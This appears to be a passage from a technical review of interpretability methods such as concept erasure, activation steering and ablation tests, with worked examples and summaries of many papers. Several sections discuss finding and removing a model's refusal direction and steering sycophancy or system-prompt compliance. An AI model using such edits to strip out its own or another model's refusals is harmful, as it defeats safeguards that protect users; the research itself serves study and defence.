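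1. The average output of a linear predictor over a group equals its output for the group's average hidden state.
2. For a convex loss, such as the cross-entropy used in logistic regression, the average loss over a group is at least the loss of the average output. This is Jensen's inequality.
3. If all groups have the same average hidden state, they also have the same average output. The predictor's loss is then at least the loss of giving that one output to every example.

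With two groups, deleting the mean difference already makes the averages equal. Many other edits do so too, and LEACE picks the one that changes the hidden states least in mean squared distance. For two groups its formula simplifies to

x' = x − Δμ [w · (x − μ)] / (w · Δμ)

where μ is the overall average and w is the Fisher discriminant Σ⁻¹Δμ. LEACE therefore uses the best probe to measure the concept and the mean difference to change it, which fits the division of labour that Sadeghi and Becker found between probing and steering.

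LEACE can change the hidden states much less than plain deletion does. In the previous section's two-number example, the first number contained the concept plus a disturbance such as text length, and the second contained only the disturbance. Deleting the mean difference, (2, 0), removes the whole first number, including the disturbance, for a mean squared change of 11. LEACE replaces the first number with 0.9 times the second, for a mean squared change of 2.9. Both edits make the group averages equal, but LEACE keeps most of the disturbance for later layers that use it. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that the two edits are the same if the hidden states have an average of zero and an identity covariance matrix.

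Linear erasure does not remove all information about a concept, and later layers may still detect the concept because they are nonlinear. Even a linear score can retain some information. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that equal average scores for examples with and without the label do not guarantee an AUROC of 0.5. Suppose three examples with the label score −1, −1 and 2, and all examples without it score 0. Both averages are 0, but an example without the label outranks one with it two times out of three. Later layers can also rebuild the concept from other tokens, so *LEACE* includes concept scrubbing, which applies the eraser at every layer in turn.

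### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used INLP to test whether BERT needs grammatical information to predict words. They erased one kind of information from the hidden states and measured how much word prediction worsened. As one control, they deleted the same number of random directions. In a second control, they supplied the erased labels as an extra input and retrained the layers after the edit. If accuracy recovers, the erasure probably did not destroy much else.

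Erasing information about coarse parts of speech, such as noun and verb, removed 264 directions and cut word-prediction accuracy from 94% to 62%. Removing 264 random directions only cut it to 90%. Erasing the markers for where a phrase starts left accuracy at 94%, even though a probe had identified them with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% from always guessing the more common label. So the information was present, but word prediction did not depend on it at that point in the network. Elazar and colleagues suggest that an earlier layer may already have used it.

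The result for dependency labels, which record the grammatical role of each word, was much less informative. INLP deleted 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and accuracy fell to 7%, but deleting 738 random directions cut it to 12%. With only 30 dimensions left, almost any deletion would have lowered accuracy sharply.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment with erasure methods that alter the representations less. Mean projection deletes one direction per class, the average of that class minus the average of all the others. It removed 41, 45 and 12 directions for the three kinds of information, compared with 779, 765 and 240 for INLP. Word-prediction accuracy was 94.1% before any deletion, and the table shows it after each erasure and after the matching random deletion.

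| Information erased | INLP / random | Mean projection / random | LEACE / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 8.7 / 4.7 | 79.5 / 94.0 | 86.8 / 93.7 |
| Fine parts of speech | 14.6 / 4.9 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 71.0 / 94.0 |
| Coarse parts of speech | 73.0 / 90.2 | 86.9 / 94.1 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

With INLP, random deletion did more damage than the targeted erasure in two of the three cases, so the drop in those cases can't be attributed to losing grammatical information. With the other two methods, the targeted erasure always did more damage than random deletion, but the information appeared less important than it had with INLP. Erasing dependency labels lowered performance by 85 points with INLP, 15 with mean projection and 7 with LEACE. BERT does seem to use dependency labels, but the estimate of how much depends heavily on the erasure method.

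A random control can also mislead by chance. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) kept only a few random directions of a model's hidden state and deleted the rest. Depending on the draw, keeping three directions could preserve the model's original accuracy or leave it far lower. A researcher who compares a candidate direction with only one random draw could therefore reach the wrong conclusion.

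Removing a random direction can also be a poor control because it changes the hidden state much less than removing the candidate direction does. If a hidden state has 4,096 numbers and a length of 10, its component along a random direction is typically about 10/√4096 ≈ 0.16. If its component along the candidate is 3, removing the candidate is an edit about twenty times as large. This difference in size may explain some of the gap between the targeted and random figures for mean projection and LEACE. A fairer control subtracts a random vector of the same length as the real edit at each token.

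### When removal shows too little

Removing a component can also leave behaviour unchanged even though the model was using it. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers disable one attention layer, another often partly compensates. It also found that late feed-forward layers normally lower the score of the most likely next token. If an earlier layer stops raising that score, the late layers lower it less, so the final prediction changes less than expected.

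Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested how much the rest of a model compensates when an individual attention head is removed. They used several families of models and text from the full training distribution instead of a narrow task. The compensation was usually incomplete and varied a lot between prompts, though on some prompts it exceeded the head's original effect. They traced part of it to small sets of neurons that normally cancel the head's output and cancel less once the head is removed.

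Another part of the repair comes from the normalisation before the model's final output, which divides the hidden state by roughly its length. Suppose the hidden state has 4 units pointing towards the correct answer and 3 units perpendicular to it, so its length is 5 and the answer's normalised score is 0.8. One head supplied 3 of the 4 units. Removing that head leaves 1 unit, which would give a score of 0.2 if the length stayed at 5. But the length falls to √(1 + 9) ≈ 3.16, so the score is 0.32. Normalisation alone offsets about a fifth of the drop, without any later layer changing its output.

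Removing a direction can also have no effect because of redundancy. If either of two directions is enough to trigger a behaviour and both are active, the behaviour still occurs after one is removed. To see an effect, the researcher would have to remove both, which requires knowing about the second. One method reviewed in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* removes the main components first and then looks for others whose removal now has a larger effect than before.

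Most of this evidence is about attention heads and layers, and single directions may behave differently. Even when a direction is removed at every layer, the model may still produce the behaviour through another direction. A null result therefore shows only that the model can produce the behaviour without the component, not that it normally does so.

### Choosing the strength of an addition

In an addition test, researchers must choose how strongly to add the direction, and the result can change completely with that choice. They therefore often try several strengths and plot the behaviour against them in a dose-response curve.

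In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B contradictory instructions. For example, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) might ask for an answer in JSON, a data format, while the user asked for plain text. They trained a logistic-regression probe for each of four such conflicts, averaged the four directions and added the result at layer 12. The model followed the system prompt in 13.2% of its coherent answers without the edit, 39.5% at strength 5, 45.6% at strength 6 and 53.0% at strength 7. The share then levelled off, and at strength 10 the model began to repeat itself badly. Testing only at strength 10 would have suggested that the direction mostly breaks the model.

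A curve also helps to separate an effect specific to the direction from general damage to the model. If the direction itself matters, positive and negative strengths should push the behaviour in opposite ways, whereas general damage would more often push it the same way for both signs.

*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered an OLMo model towards (positive) or away from (negative) a type of story event labelled "social", and compared both with steering along a random direction and with no steering. It used 100 matched random seeds at each of six strengths. At strength 16, the random direction lowered the outcome by 6.6 percentage points compared with no steering. Compared with the random direction, positive steering raised the outcome by 23.7 points and negative steering lowered it by 17.8. These figures imply a rise of about 17.1 points and a fall of about 24.4 compared with no steering.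 Both signs worked as intended, but positive steering seems stronger when the baseline is the random direction, and negative steering seems stronger when it is no steering.

The results at lower strengths were less clear. At strength 4, the 95% confidence intervals for both signs excluded zero, but neither result was significant after correction for multiple tests. At strength 8, only negative steering had a significant effect compared with no steering.

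Researchers can measure the strength a in units of σ, the standard deviation of the score r · x over ordinary text. A strength of a = 3σ then moves the score by three standard deviations. This lets researchers compare strengths across models whose hidden states have very different lengths.

Large pushes take the hidden state out of its natural range along r. They also shrink its other components, because each attention and feed-forward block normalises its input before using it. Suppose x has a length of 10 and is perpendicular to r. After a push of 5, the cosine between the new state and the old one is 10/√125 ≈ 0.89. After a push of 30 it is 0.32, and as the push grows, the normalised state approaches r whatever the prompt was. The later blocks then receive nearly the same input at every token, which may be why strong steering so often leads to repetition. A model's behaviour at such strengths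 is also poor evidence about the direction's role in ordinary text.

Balp-Straffon and colleagues tried an alternative that sets the score to a fixed target T, using x' = x + (T − r · x) r. This is the removal formula with c = T. At a matched scale it peaked at 52.2%, close to the 53.0% from ordinary addition. Its main advantage was more coherent text at extreme strengths.

### Examples that move the wrong way

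An edit's average effect can be positive even if the edit backfires on many prompts. For example, if steering raises the log-odds of the intended answer by 1 on 60 prompts and lowers them by 0.5 on the other 40, the average change is +0.4.

*Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found that, in many of its datasets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half the prompts. Much of the variation between prompts came from irrelevant features, such as how the prompt presented the option that stood for the behaviour. Balancing these features in the data used to compute the steering directions did not solve the problem.

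A short post, *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, shows how easily a plot of average effects can hide opposite effects on individual prompts. On a dataset about support for gun rights, the average effect rose smoothly with intervention strength, while a substantial share of prompts moved the other way. The post also describes a sparse-autoencoder feature that seemed important for completing sentences with the right name, but its effect came entirely from sentences with the names in one particular order. The discussion below the post recommends reporting the variance along with the mean, and warns that testing one explanation of the variance after another until something fits would be a form of p-hacking.

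Later work confirmed the pattern and found a partial predictor of it. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), directions computed from several types of prompt all had positive average effects, but 29–43% of samples moved the wrong way, depending on the prompt type. In the six least steerable datasets, about half did. These studies measured differences in the model's log-odds between two answers, which do not vary from run to run for a given prompt. The reversals are therefore not sampling noise, though some may be too small to change an answer.

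Steering had larger effects and moved fewer prompts the wrong way in datasets where the displacements between paired training examples had higher cosine similarity to one another. This makes sense because an average of displacements that point in many different directions represents few of them well.

Agreement also affects how much data the direction needs. If all displacements have the same length and the average cosine between two of them is ρ, then two mean differences computed from separate sets of n pairs have a cosine of roughly

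ρ / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With ten pairs, this is 0.91 for ρ = 0.5 but only 0.53 for ρ = 0.1. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compared directions from small subsets with a reference direction from 500 samples and observed the same tendency, with directions generally settling faster in the more steerable datasets. A researcher can compute the agreement before running any steering test, but the evidence is a correlation across datasets, so computing the agreement does not replace looking at individual prompts.

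### Random directions and positive controls

An edit along almost any direction has some effect, so a candidate's effect needs to be clearly larger than those of random edits of the same size. One random direction cannot show how much these effects vary. If the candidate has a larger effect than each of 20 random directions, its p-value is about 0.048, by the same counting rule as for random networks. This assumes the researcher did not pick the candidate because it had a large effect on the same data.

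A positive control is an edit that should change the behaviour. If it doesn't, the test could not have detected an effect at that place, so a null result for the candidate direction means little.

Zlotnikov, Alali and Ben-Shahar (2026), in *Knocked Off Course*, used both controls on three models that operate simulated robots. The models receive camera images and a description of a person, and output movements that make the robot follow that person. A disturbance, like a bump in the road, sometimes turns the robot away. The researchers trained linear probes to read which way the robot had turned from the hidden state at the token where the model decides how to move, and asked whether the models use this information to turn back.

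The addition test pushed the hidden state three standard deviations along the direction, as if the robot had turned further than it had. If the models used the direction, this push should have strengthened the corrective turn, and removing the direction should have weakened it. The push was compared with 20 pushes of the same length in random directions. A push along a direction for the person's position served as a positive control.

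The positive control measurably changed the turn in six of the nine combinations of model and dataset. Zlotnikov and colleagues conclude that the other three "give no reading". In the six, the push never strengthened the corrective turn, and for a model called Uni-NaVid it weakened the turn on two datasets by more than any random direction did. Without the positive control, they might have reported nine failures to find an effect instead of six.

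For OmTrackVLA on one dataset, the push strengthened the corrective turn by 0.0021 standard deviations of the model's normal turning, which is within the range of average effects from random directions (−0.0032 to +0.0032). The 95% confidence interval, 0.0013 to 0.0030, excludes zero, but it accounts only for the choice of episodes, not for the fact that an arbitrary direction would also have had some effect.

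The removal test had no such baseline, because the random directions were matched to the length of the push. In OmTrackVLA, removal weakened the corrective turn by 0.0148 standard deviations on one dataset, nearly three times the effect of the positive control. But removal edited every layer from three before the decision state through the last, while the positive control edited only one. Removal also had little practical effect, lowering the share of turns in the right direction from 72.4% to 72.2%.

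### Side effects and coherence

Two edits of the same length can disturb a model by very different amounts, so a random control should ideally match the candidate's side effect K as well as its length. K covers only predictions on existing text. When a model writes its own text, each altered token becomes part of the input for later tokens, so small changes can build up even if K is low. Researchers therefore also need to check the text the edited model produces.

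Balp-Straffon and colleagues show that automatic scoring can count broken answers as successes. They scored answers with simple programs that checked, for instance, whether an answer was valid JSON or used the past tense. In one setting, they added a probe direction trained on all the conflicts together, and the programs scored 27.6% of answers as following the system prompt. But 98.3% of the answers were repetition loops. Each setting had 768 answers, so about 212 counted as successes while only about 13 were free of loops, which means at least about 199 of the successes were loops.

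They dealt with this by labelling each answer for quality and computing the success rate among coherent answers only. That removes the loops but can create a new bias. Suppose a model succeeds on 10 of 100 prompts, and an edit makes 80 of the other answers incoherent without changing anything else. The success rate among coherent answers rises from 10% to 50%, although the edit produced no new successes. Reporting the share of coherent answers, or counting incoherent ones as failures, avoids this.

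Fluent text can also pass an automatic check that it should fail. In one conflict, the system prompt asked for the present tense and the user asked for the past tense. The program counted an answer as present tense if it had few past-tense verbs. At strength 5, the edited model answered a question about saving money with gloomy predictions in the future tense, starting with the claim that the user would not find any practical ways to save. The program counted this as following the system prompt. Checking for present-tense verbs would have caught the error, but a researcher may only discover the need for this by reading some of the answers that passed.

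## When removal and addition disagree

Researchers often test a direction both by removing it and by adding it, and it can pass one test and fail the other. The disagreement may reveal how the model produces the behaviour, or it may come from the choice of prompts, dose or layer.

### Two components

Suppose a behaviour depends on two components, A and B, each either present in a hidden state (1) or absent (0). A researcher tests A by setting it to 0 (removal) or 1 (addition). The table shows whether the behaviour occurs if either component is enough, and if both are required. Bold marks the cases where the edit changes the behaviour.

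| A, B in the input | Either is enough: no edit | A removed | A added | Both needed: no edit | A removed | A added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | on | on | on | on | **off** | on |
| 0, 0 | off | off | **on** | off | off | off |
| 1, 0 | on | **off** | on | off | off | off |
| 0, 1 | on | on | on | off | off | **on** |

Researchers usually run removal tests on prompts that show the behaviour and addition tests on prompts that do not. With two components, A and B, that could mean removing A from an input that has both and adding A to an input that has neither. If either component is enough to produce the behaviour, removing A changes nothing because B is still there, but adding A switches the behaviour on. If the model needs both, removing A switches the behaviour off, but adding A does nothing without B.

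These results depend on the prompt. Removal works in the either-is-enough model if the input has only A, and addition works in the both-needed model if the input already has B. A researcher who runs both tests on a wider range of prompts may therefore find that the tests disagree on only some of them.

Activation patching copies part of a network's internal state from a run on one prompt into a run on another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there predicts "Prize" when it receives both words. Replacing the head's output with its output on random words breaks the prediction, so the head is necessary. Copying the head's normal output into a run on random words does not produce "Prize", because "Peace" is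 missing.

An addition test can also add more of a component than the model ever produces. Suppose A and B each normally reach at most 1, and the behaviour switches on when A + B reaches 2, so the model normally needs both. In an input with neither, adding 1 to A does nothing, but adding 2 switches the behaviour on without B. If the later layers instead multiply the components and require A × B to reach 1, no amount of A switches the behaviour on while B is 0.

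Strong negative steering can also suppress a behaviour that survives removal. If the behaviour occurs whenever A + B ≥ 1, where A and B are the components along two directions, and both equal 1, then setting A to 0 leaves a sum of 1 and the behaviour continues. Subtracting 2 from A lowers the sum to 0 and stops it.

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) calls this kind of redundancy overdetermination and argues that tests that change a component systematically miss the redundant causes. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for redundant causes in GPT-2 small, using the name-completion task from the previous section. They sorted connections between components into three types: OR (either is enough), AND (both are needed) and ADDER (each contributes separately to a sum). They then removed one or two connections into the same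 component and measured the change in the model's predictions.

Removing two AND connections had about the same effect as removing one. Removing one OR connection had little effect. Removing two ADDER connections had a much larger effect than removing one. The OR result follows partly from the definition, because Chen and colleagues classified a connection as OR if a search based on removal missed it but a search based on restoration found it. Still, the OR connections into a component almost always came from components with the same function, as expected of backups, while AND connections typically came from components with different functions.

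### Ceilings and the position of zero

A removal test can fail to show a direction's effect when the behaviour is so strong that a moderate change in log-odds barely changes its rate. Suppose a direction contributes 2 to the log-odds of a refusal. On clearly harmful prompts, removing it lowers the log-odds from 6 to 4, and the refusal rate falls only from 99.8% to 98.2%. On borderline prompts where the direction is absent, adding it raises the log-odds from −1 to 1, and the refusal rate rises from 27% to 73%. With 100 prompts in each test, the researcher would probably see a large effect of addition and almost none of removal, although both edits changed the log-odds by 2. Removal can also show little effect when the behaviour is rare. If only 3 of 100 prompts produce it, removal can't lower its rate by more than 3 percentage points.

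Heimersheim and Nanda recommend measuring log-odds for this reason. But they warn that an edit that merely damages the model can push its predictions towards an even split. On the harmful prompts above, such damage would lower the log-odds of a refusal and look like a successful removal. A researcher can check for this by making random edits of the same size.

Removal can also fail if examples without the label do not have an average score of zero along the direction. Suppose the behaviour occurs when the score is above −2, and the average score is 2 with the label and −6 without it. Projection to zero moves a typical labelled example from 2 to 0, which is still above −2, so the behaviour continues. Adding 8 to a typical unlabelled example moves it from −6 to 2 and switches the behaviour on. Affine ablation would have set the labelled example's score to −6, the unlabelled average, and stopped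 the behaviour.

If the averages are 10 and 6 and the threshold is 8, projection to zero stops the behaviour, but it also pushes the score 6 units below the unlabelled average and may damage the output. *Centered Ablation* (2026) studies removal at the last layer, where the edit can have too little effect or make the output collapse. It argues that correcting the average is not always enough, because the scores also contain variation unrelated to the label, so it corrects the direction itself. Of the directions it tested, the one that best separated the two groups was the least effective to remove.

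### Directions that mix a cause with a correlate

A direction can combine a feature the model uses with one that only correlates with the label. Suppose the first number in a hidden state causes a behaviour when it is above 2.5, and the second represents the formality of the text, which has no effect on the behaviour. In the extraction data, the labelled examples were also more formal, so the mean difference points along r = (0.6, 0.8).

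A test prompt with the cause but neutral formality has the state (5, 0). Removal subtracts 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4), which leaves 3.2 of the cause, so the behaviour continues. Adding r at strength 5 to the state (0, 0) gives (3, 4), and the behaviour switches on.

In general, if the angle between r and the cause is θ, removing r deletes only a fraction cos²θ of the cause from such a prompt, which is 36% here. Adding r supplies cos θ units of the cause per unit of strength, so the researcher can compensate for a small cosine by increasing the strength. With a cosine of 0.3, removal would delete 9% of the cause, but addition at about 3.3 times the strength would supply as much of it as the pure direction would. A poorly aligned direction is therefore more likely to pass an addition test than a removal test.

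Removal can even strengthen the behaviour. An informal prompt with the state (5, −5) has a score of 3 − 4 = −1 along r, so removing its component along r adds (0.6, 0.8) to the state. This raises the first coordinate, which causes the behaviour, from 5 to 5.6.

### A necessity check for safety probes

A LessWrong post from April 2026, *A necessity check for linear safety probes*, attributes some failed removal tests to mixtures of this kind. It compares three uses of a direction. "Detect" means predicting the behaviour from the score. "Steer" means subtracting multiples of the direction at the probe's layer, and larger multiples should lower the rate of the behaviour more. "Silence" means removing the direction at every token, which should also lower the rate.

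The post takes directions from the mean difference and from logistic regression, and tests them for refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). It reports that steering worked in every panel, meaning every combination of model and behaviour. It also reports that detection generally reached an AUROC of at least 0.91, although its table gives 0.49 for the mean difference in Mistral. The results for silencing conflict:

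| Model and behaviour | Layer | Removing the mean difference | Removing the logistic-regression direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, refusal | 12 | works | works |
| Gemma-2, refusal | 18 | behaviour rises by 3 points | works |
| Llama-3, sycophancy | 12 | works | no effect |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3, refusal | 14 | fails | fails at 3 of 4 checkpoints |

Neither way of extracting a direction was consistently better. The post treats steering as a test of sufficiency, but subtracting a direction tests whether this can suppress the behaviour, not whether the direction is enough to produce it. A large subtraction can also push the score well past zero, whereas removal stops at zero, so the steering results may have been better partly because the edits were larger.

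The post tests whether a mean difference contains a correlate by deleting the main axis of variation within the groups, recomputing the mean difference and taking the cosine between the old and new directions. In Gemma-2 the cosine was 0.54. Removing the original direction had raised the refusal rate by 3 points, but removing the corrected direction lowered it by 17, which fits the idea that the original contained a correlate. The cosine was 0.12 in Mistral. In Llama-3 it was at least 0.92 for refusal and 1.00 for sycophancy, where the correction changed nothing.

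The post turns this into a procedure. The researcher uses the original mean difference if the cosine is at least 0.80 and the corrected one otherwise. The researcher then removes the chosen direction and computes a 95% confidence interval for the change in the behaviour's rate. If the interval lies entirely on the expected side of zero, the researcher accepts the direction as a causal handle; otherwise, the procedure raises an alarm. According to the post, the procedure finds all 17 causal handles among 22 test cases, or cells, and raises an alarm for the other 5.

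The main weakness is that the author fitted the 0.80 threshold on the same 22 cells used to evaluate it. No cosines fell between 0.55 and 0.92, and any threshold in that gap makes the same choices, so the perfect score is no evidence that 0.80 would work for a new model or behaviour, as the author acknowledges. A proper test would fix the threshold before applying it to new models and behaviours. The post also overstates what an alarm means when it concludes that no linear direction at that layer silences the behaviour. The procedure removes only one direction per case, and the results for sycophancy in Llama-3 show that one direction can fail at a layer where another works.

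### Edits at different layers and tokens

Removal and addition tests often edit different parts of the network. Say the blocks at layers 5, 10, 15 and 20 each write 2 units along a direction, and the behaviour occurs if the final total is at least 3:

1. Without an edit, the total is 8 and the behaviour occurs.
2. Removing the direction after layer 10 deletes 4 units, but layers 15 and 20 write another 4, so the behaviour still occurs.
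3. Removing the direction after every layer brings the total to 0 and stops the behaviour.
4. On a prompt where no block writes along the direction, adding 4 units after layer 10 switches the behaviour on.

If the researcher edits only layer 10 in both tests, addition passes and removal fails. Removing the direction at every layer makes the removal test fairer, but then the two tests no longer edit the same layers. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) has this mismatch. To make a model's answers resemble those in human transcripts, it adds a direction at every token after one layer. To try to undo an impairment, it removes the direction after every block. It also tries subtracting the direction at a single layer, which matches the addition more closely.

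The addition test in that experiment had a second advantage because it could reach the target at any of 64 combinations of layer and strength (8 of each), while removal has no strength to adjust. Researchers comparing the two tests should therefore check the chosen addition setting on new prompts.

Adding a direction at a single setting can also fail just because the layer and strength were poorly chosen. *CLaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for steering models to answer in a given language, found that the best strength depends on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probe directions at strengths 1.0 and 2.5 worked only in very early layers, and more strength was needed after layer 10. A researcher who tested only strength 2.5 at layer 15 might have concluded that the direction was not enough to change the language of the answer.

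The choice of tokens can cause a similar mismatch. If a model decides on its answer while reading the question, removing a direction only from the answer tokens comes too late to change that decision. Adding the same direction to those tokens may still change the answer's wording.

### Pathways the model does not normally use

Adding to a model's activations along a direction can change its output even if the model doesn't ordinarily use that direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with a small network. Its input x produces three hidden numbers, h = (x, 0, x), and its output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The first number, h₁, varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second, h₂, would affect the output but is always 0, so the paper calls it dormant. Removing h₂ changes nothing, while adding 1 to it raises the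 output by 2, so a dormant direction fails the removal test but passes the addition test.

A mixture of h₁ and h₂ can pass both tests. Take v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, and replace the score along v in a run on x = 1 with the score from a run on x = 5:

1. The hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5), so their scores along v are 1/√2 and 5/√2.
2. The edit adds the difference between the scores times v, which is (2, 2, 0).
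3. The edited state is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

The network now behaves as if its input were 5. Removing v from the run on x = 1 leaves (0.5, −0.5, 1), and the output falls from 1 to 0, so v also passes a removal test. Both edits use the variation in h₁ to change h₂, which the network does not use by itself.

Makelov and colleagues found similar behaviour in GPT-2 small on the name-completion task. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that replacing the score along it gives a desired output. The direction was in a feed-forward block and was supposed to carry the order of the two names. Replacing the score along it lowered the log-odds of the right name by 46.7% on average. When they first removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the block's output, the log-odds fell by only 13.5%. Replacing all the block's hidden activations raised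 the log-odds by 8%.

By contrast, the three corresponding drops for a direction in the residual stream were 140.7%, 127.5% and 123.6%. Makelov and colleagues therefore think the feed-forward direction activated a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. They even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers. They admit that the block might contain two real pathways that normally cancel out, but consider this less likely. They recommend searching in the residual stream and using other methods to check what the direction does.

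In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and regard such directions as facts about how networks represent information. They point out that the small network's uncontroversial direction, (0, 0, 1), also fails the test that deletes the part of a direction with no effect on the output. The deletion leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and replacing the score along it moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of from 1 to 5, so 20% of the original effect remains.

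This objection depends on how one scales the remainder. Wu and colleagues claim that rescaling it to length 1 would make the loss larger. In this network, however, the rescaled direction is (0, 2, 1)/√5, and replacing the score along it gives an output of exactly 5. The supposedly illusory direction leaves the same remainder, so it also keeps its full effect. We therefore cannot use this small network to tell whether the test works.

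Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2, where the feed-forward edit changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. They interpret this as a failure to find any relevant structure, and warn that a large percentage drop in log-odds can be trivial. For example, if the model gives the right name a probability of 50.5%, lowering it to 50.25% halves the log-odds without changing the answer. But in this experiment the odds of the right name averaged about 33 to 1, so a 46.7% drop in log-odds would bring them to roughly 6 to 1, which is a sizeable effect even if it rarely changes the answer.

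Their criticism of a second experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction for factual recall on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction can succeed by supplying the answer, even if it plays no part in how the model recalls facts.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compare the effect of a learned direction with the effect of replacing the whole hidden state at the same place. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. If one direction has three times the effect of the whole state, the rest of the state must have twice the whole state's effect in the opposite direction. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction trained with an objective that rewards larger effects had about three times the effect of the whole state on completions of film reviews. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead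 trained directions to match the effect of the whole input, most of the excess disappeared.

They also found learned directions that had effects at places where replacing the whole state had no significant effect. Whether or not these effects are called illusions, they support the worry that a trained edit can do things the network does not do at that place. A mean difference is less exposed to this problem because it is not trained on the effects of edits. But choosing the mean difference with the largest effect from many candidates still favors large effects, as training does.

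### What each pattern of results supports

The table shows what a researcher can conclude from each combination of results and which further tests would be most useful. The conclusions apply only to the prompts, layers and doses tested.

| Removal changes the behaviour | Addition changes the behaviour | Supported conclusion | Further tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | The edited component affects the behaviour, and adding more of the direction is enough to change it | Replace the score with values from other prompts, and compare with replacing the whole state |
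| yes | no | The behaviour depends on the component, but adding the direction was not enough | Try more layers and strengths, and add the direction to prompts that may already have the other components |
| no | yes | Adding the direction is enough, but the model may not depend on it | Measure log-odds, restore the neutral average, edit every layer, and remove other candidates too |
| no | no | There is no evidence that the direction matters | Run a positive control at the same place |

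When both tests pass, the model may still have another way to produce the behaviour. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) found that adding a direction produced what it calls derailing. Removing the direction at every layer lowered the number of derailed answers from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one half of the data, and from 23 to 5 in the other. Removing a random direction left 19 and 23 derailed answers, though this is a weak control because it hardly alters the hidden state. The two halves gave similar directions, with a cosine of 0.82. The paper concludes that the direction carries "most of the behavior rather than all of it". An unused pathway can also pass both tests, so it is useful to compare the results with those from replacing the whole state. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) asks for further evidence before accepting an explanation of a circuit, including success on held-out examples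 and a simpler replacement that preserves the behaviour.

If removing a direction stops a behaviour but adding it doesn't produce the behaviour, the behaviour may also depend on another component. The researcher can test this by adding the direction on prompts that almost produce the behaviour. If the behaviour then appears, the model probably needs both components. If adding more of the direction produces the behaviour on neutral prompts, the components may add up to a threshold. If neither works, removal may have stopped the behaviour by damaging the model, and the researcher can check whether random edits of the same size also stop it.

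If only addition works, there are more explanations to separate. A clear drop in log-odds after removal points to a ceiling effect. If projection to zero fails but replacing the score with the neutral average works, zero was the wrong value. If removal works only when it covers every layer, later layers were adding the direction back. If the behaviour stops only when the researcher also removes a second direction that had no effect alone, the model had a backup or the first direction contained only part of the cause. Later layers may also compensate for the removal. If none of these tests shows an effect, the direction may be dormant. A rule that discards every candidate that fails removal treats all these cases alike, as the next section discusses.

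If neither removal nor addition changes the model's behavior but a positive control does, the researcher has some evidence against a large effect at that location. Both tests might still miss an effect if the model needs both components and the prompts used for removal contain a backup for one of them.

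## Vetoes and conjunctive rules: what they protect and what they discard

Once researchers have tested every candidate direction, they need a rule for turning the results into one choice. A common rule has three vetoes and a score:

1. Discard a candidate if adding it does not increase the behaviour.
2. Discard it if its side effect K on unrelated text exceeds a limit.
3. Discard it if it comes from one of the last layers.
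4. Of the candidates that remain, choose the one whose removal reduces the behaviour most.

Arditi and colleagues used a rule of this form in 2024 to select a direction for refusal. The rule is conjunctive, so a large removal effect cannot make up for failing a veto.

The addition test helps exclude directions whose removal stops a behaviour only by damaging the model, since adding such a direction is unlikely to produce the behaviour. The side-effect limit screens for damage more directly. The layer cut-off excludes directions so close to the output that they may only make certain words more likely. How many useful directions it also discards depends on the concept. In the truth experiments of Yu and colleagues, removal worked best at about 60–75% of the depth and much less well in the very last layers, so a cut-off at 80% would have discarded little of use. For sentiment in LLaMA, where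 steering remained strong in late layers, it could discard more.

Siu and colleagues use a shorter version of the rule in their benchmark, with a layer range, a side-effect limit of 0.1 and a validation score. In Llama-3.1-8B, the range covers every second layer from 8 to 24, so methods that remove a direction have nine settings to choose from. Methods that add a direction also try nonzero whole-number strengths from −3 to 3, which gives 54 settings. In one experiment no setting met the limit, so they left that experiment out of the results.

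Their procedure has no addition veto. Each method only has to do well at the operation it performs, whether that is removing a direction or adding one. They did not test whether adding the refusal direction makes models refuse harmful prompts more often. The models already refused more than 95% of these prompts, and earlier work had found that adding the direction makes a model refuse everything. An addition veto would be a poor filter where the behaviour has so little room to increase.

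### Why a joint claim needs no correction

To claim that a direction has both a removal effect and an addition effect, a researcher can test each at the 5% level and require both to pass. The statistician Roger Berger showed in 1982 that this needs no stricter level, although running several tests usually does, because every extra test is another chance of a false positive.

The method is called an intersection-union test. The claim is an intersection, since every effect has to be real, and the null hypothesis is a union, since it is true if at least one effect is absent. *On the Confidence Intervals in Bioequivalence Studies* (2023) gives a short proof, which runs as follows for removal and addition:

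1. Suppose the joint claim is false. Then at least one effect is absent, for example the addition effect.
2. The researcher makes the joint claim only if both tests are significant, so the addition test has to be significant.
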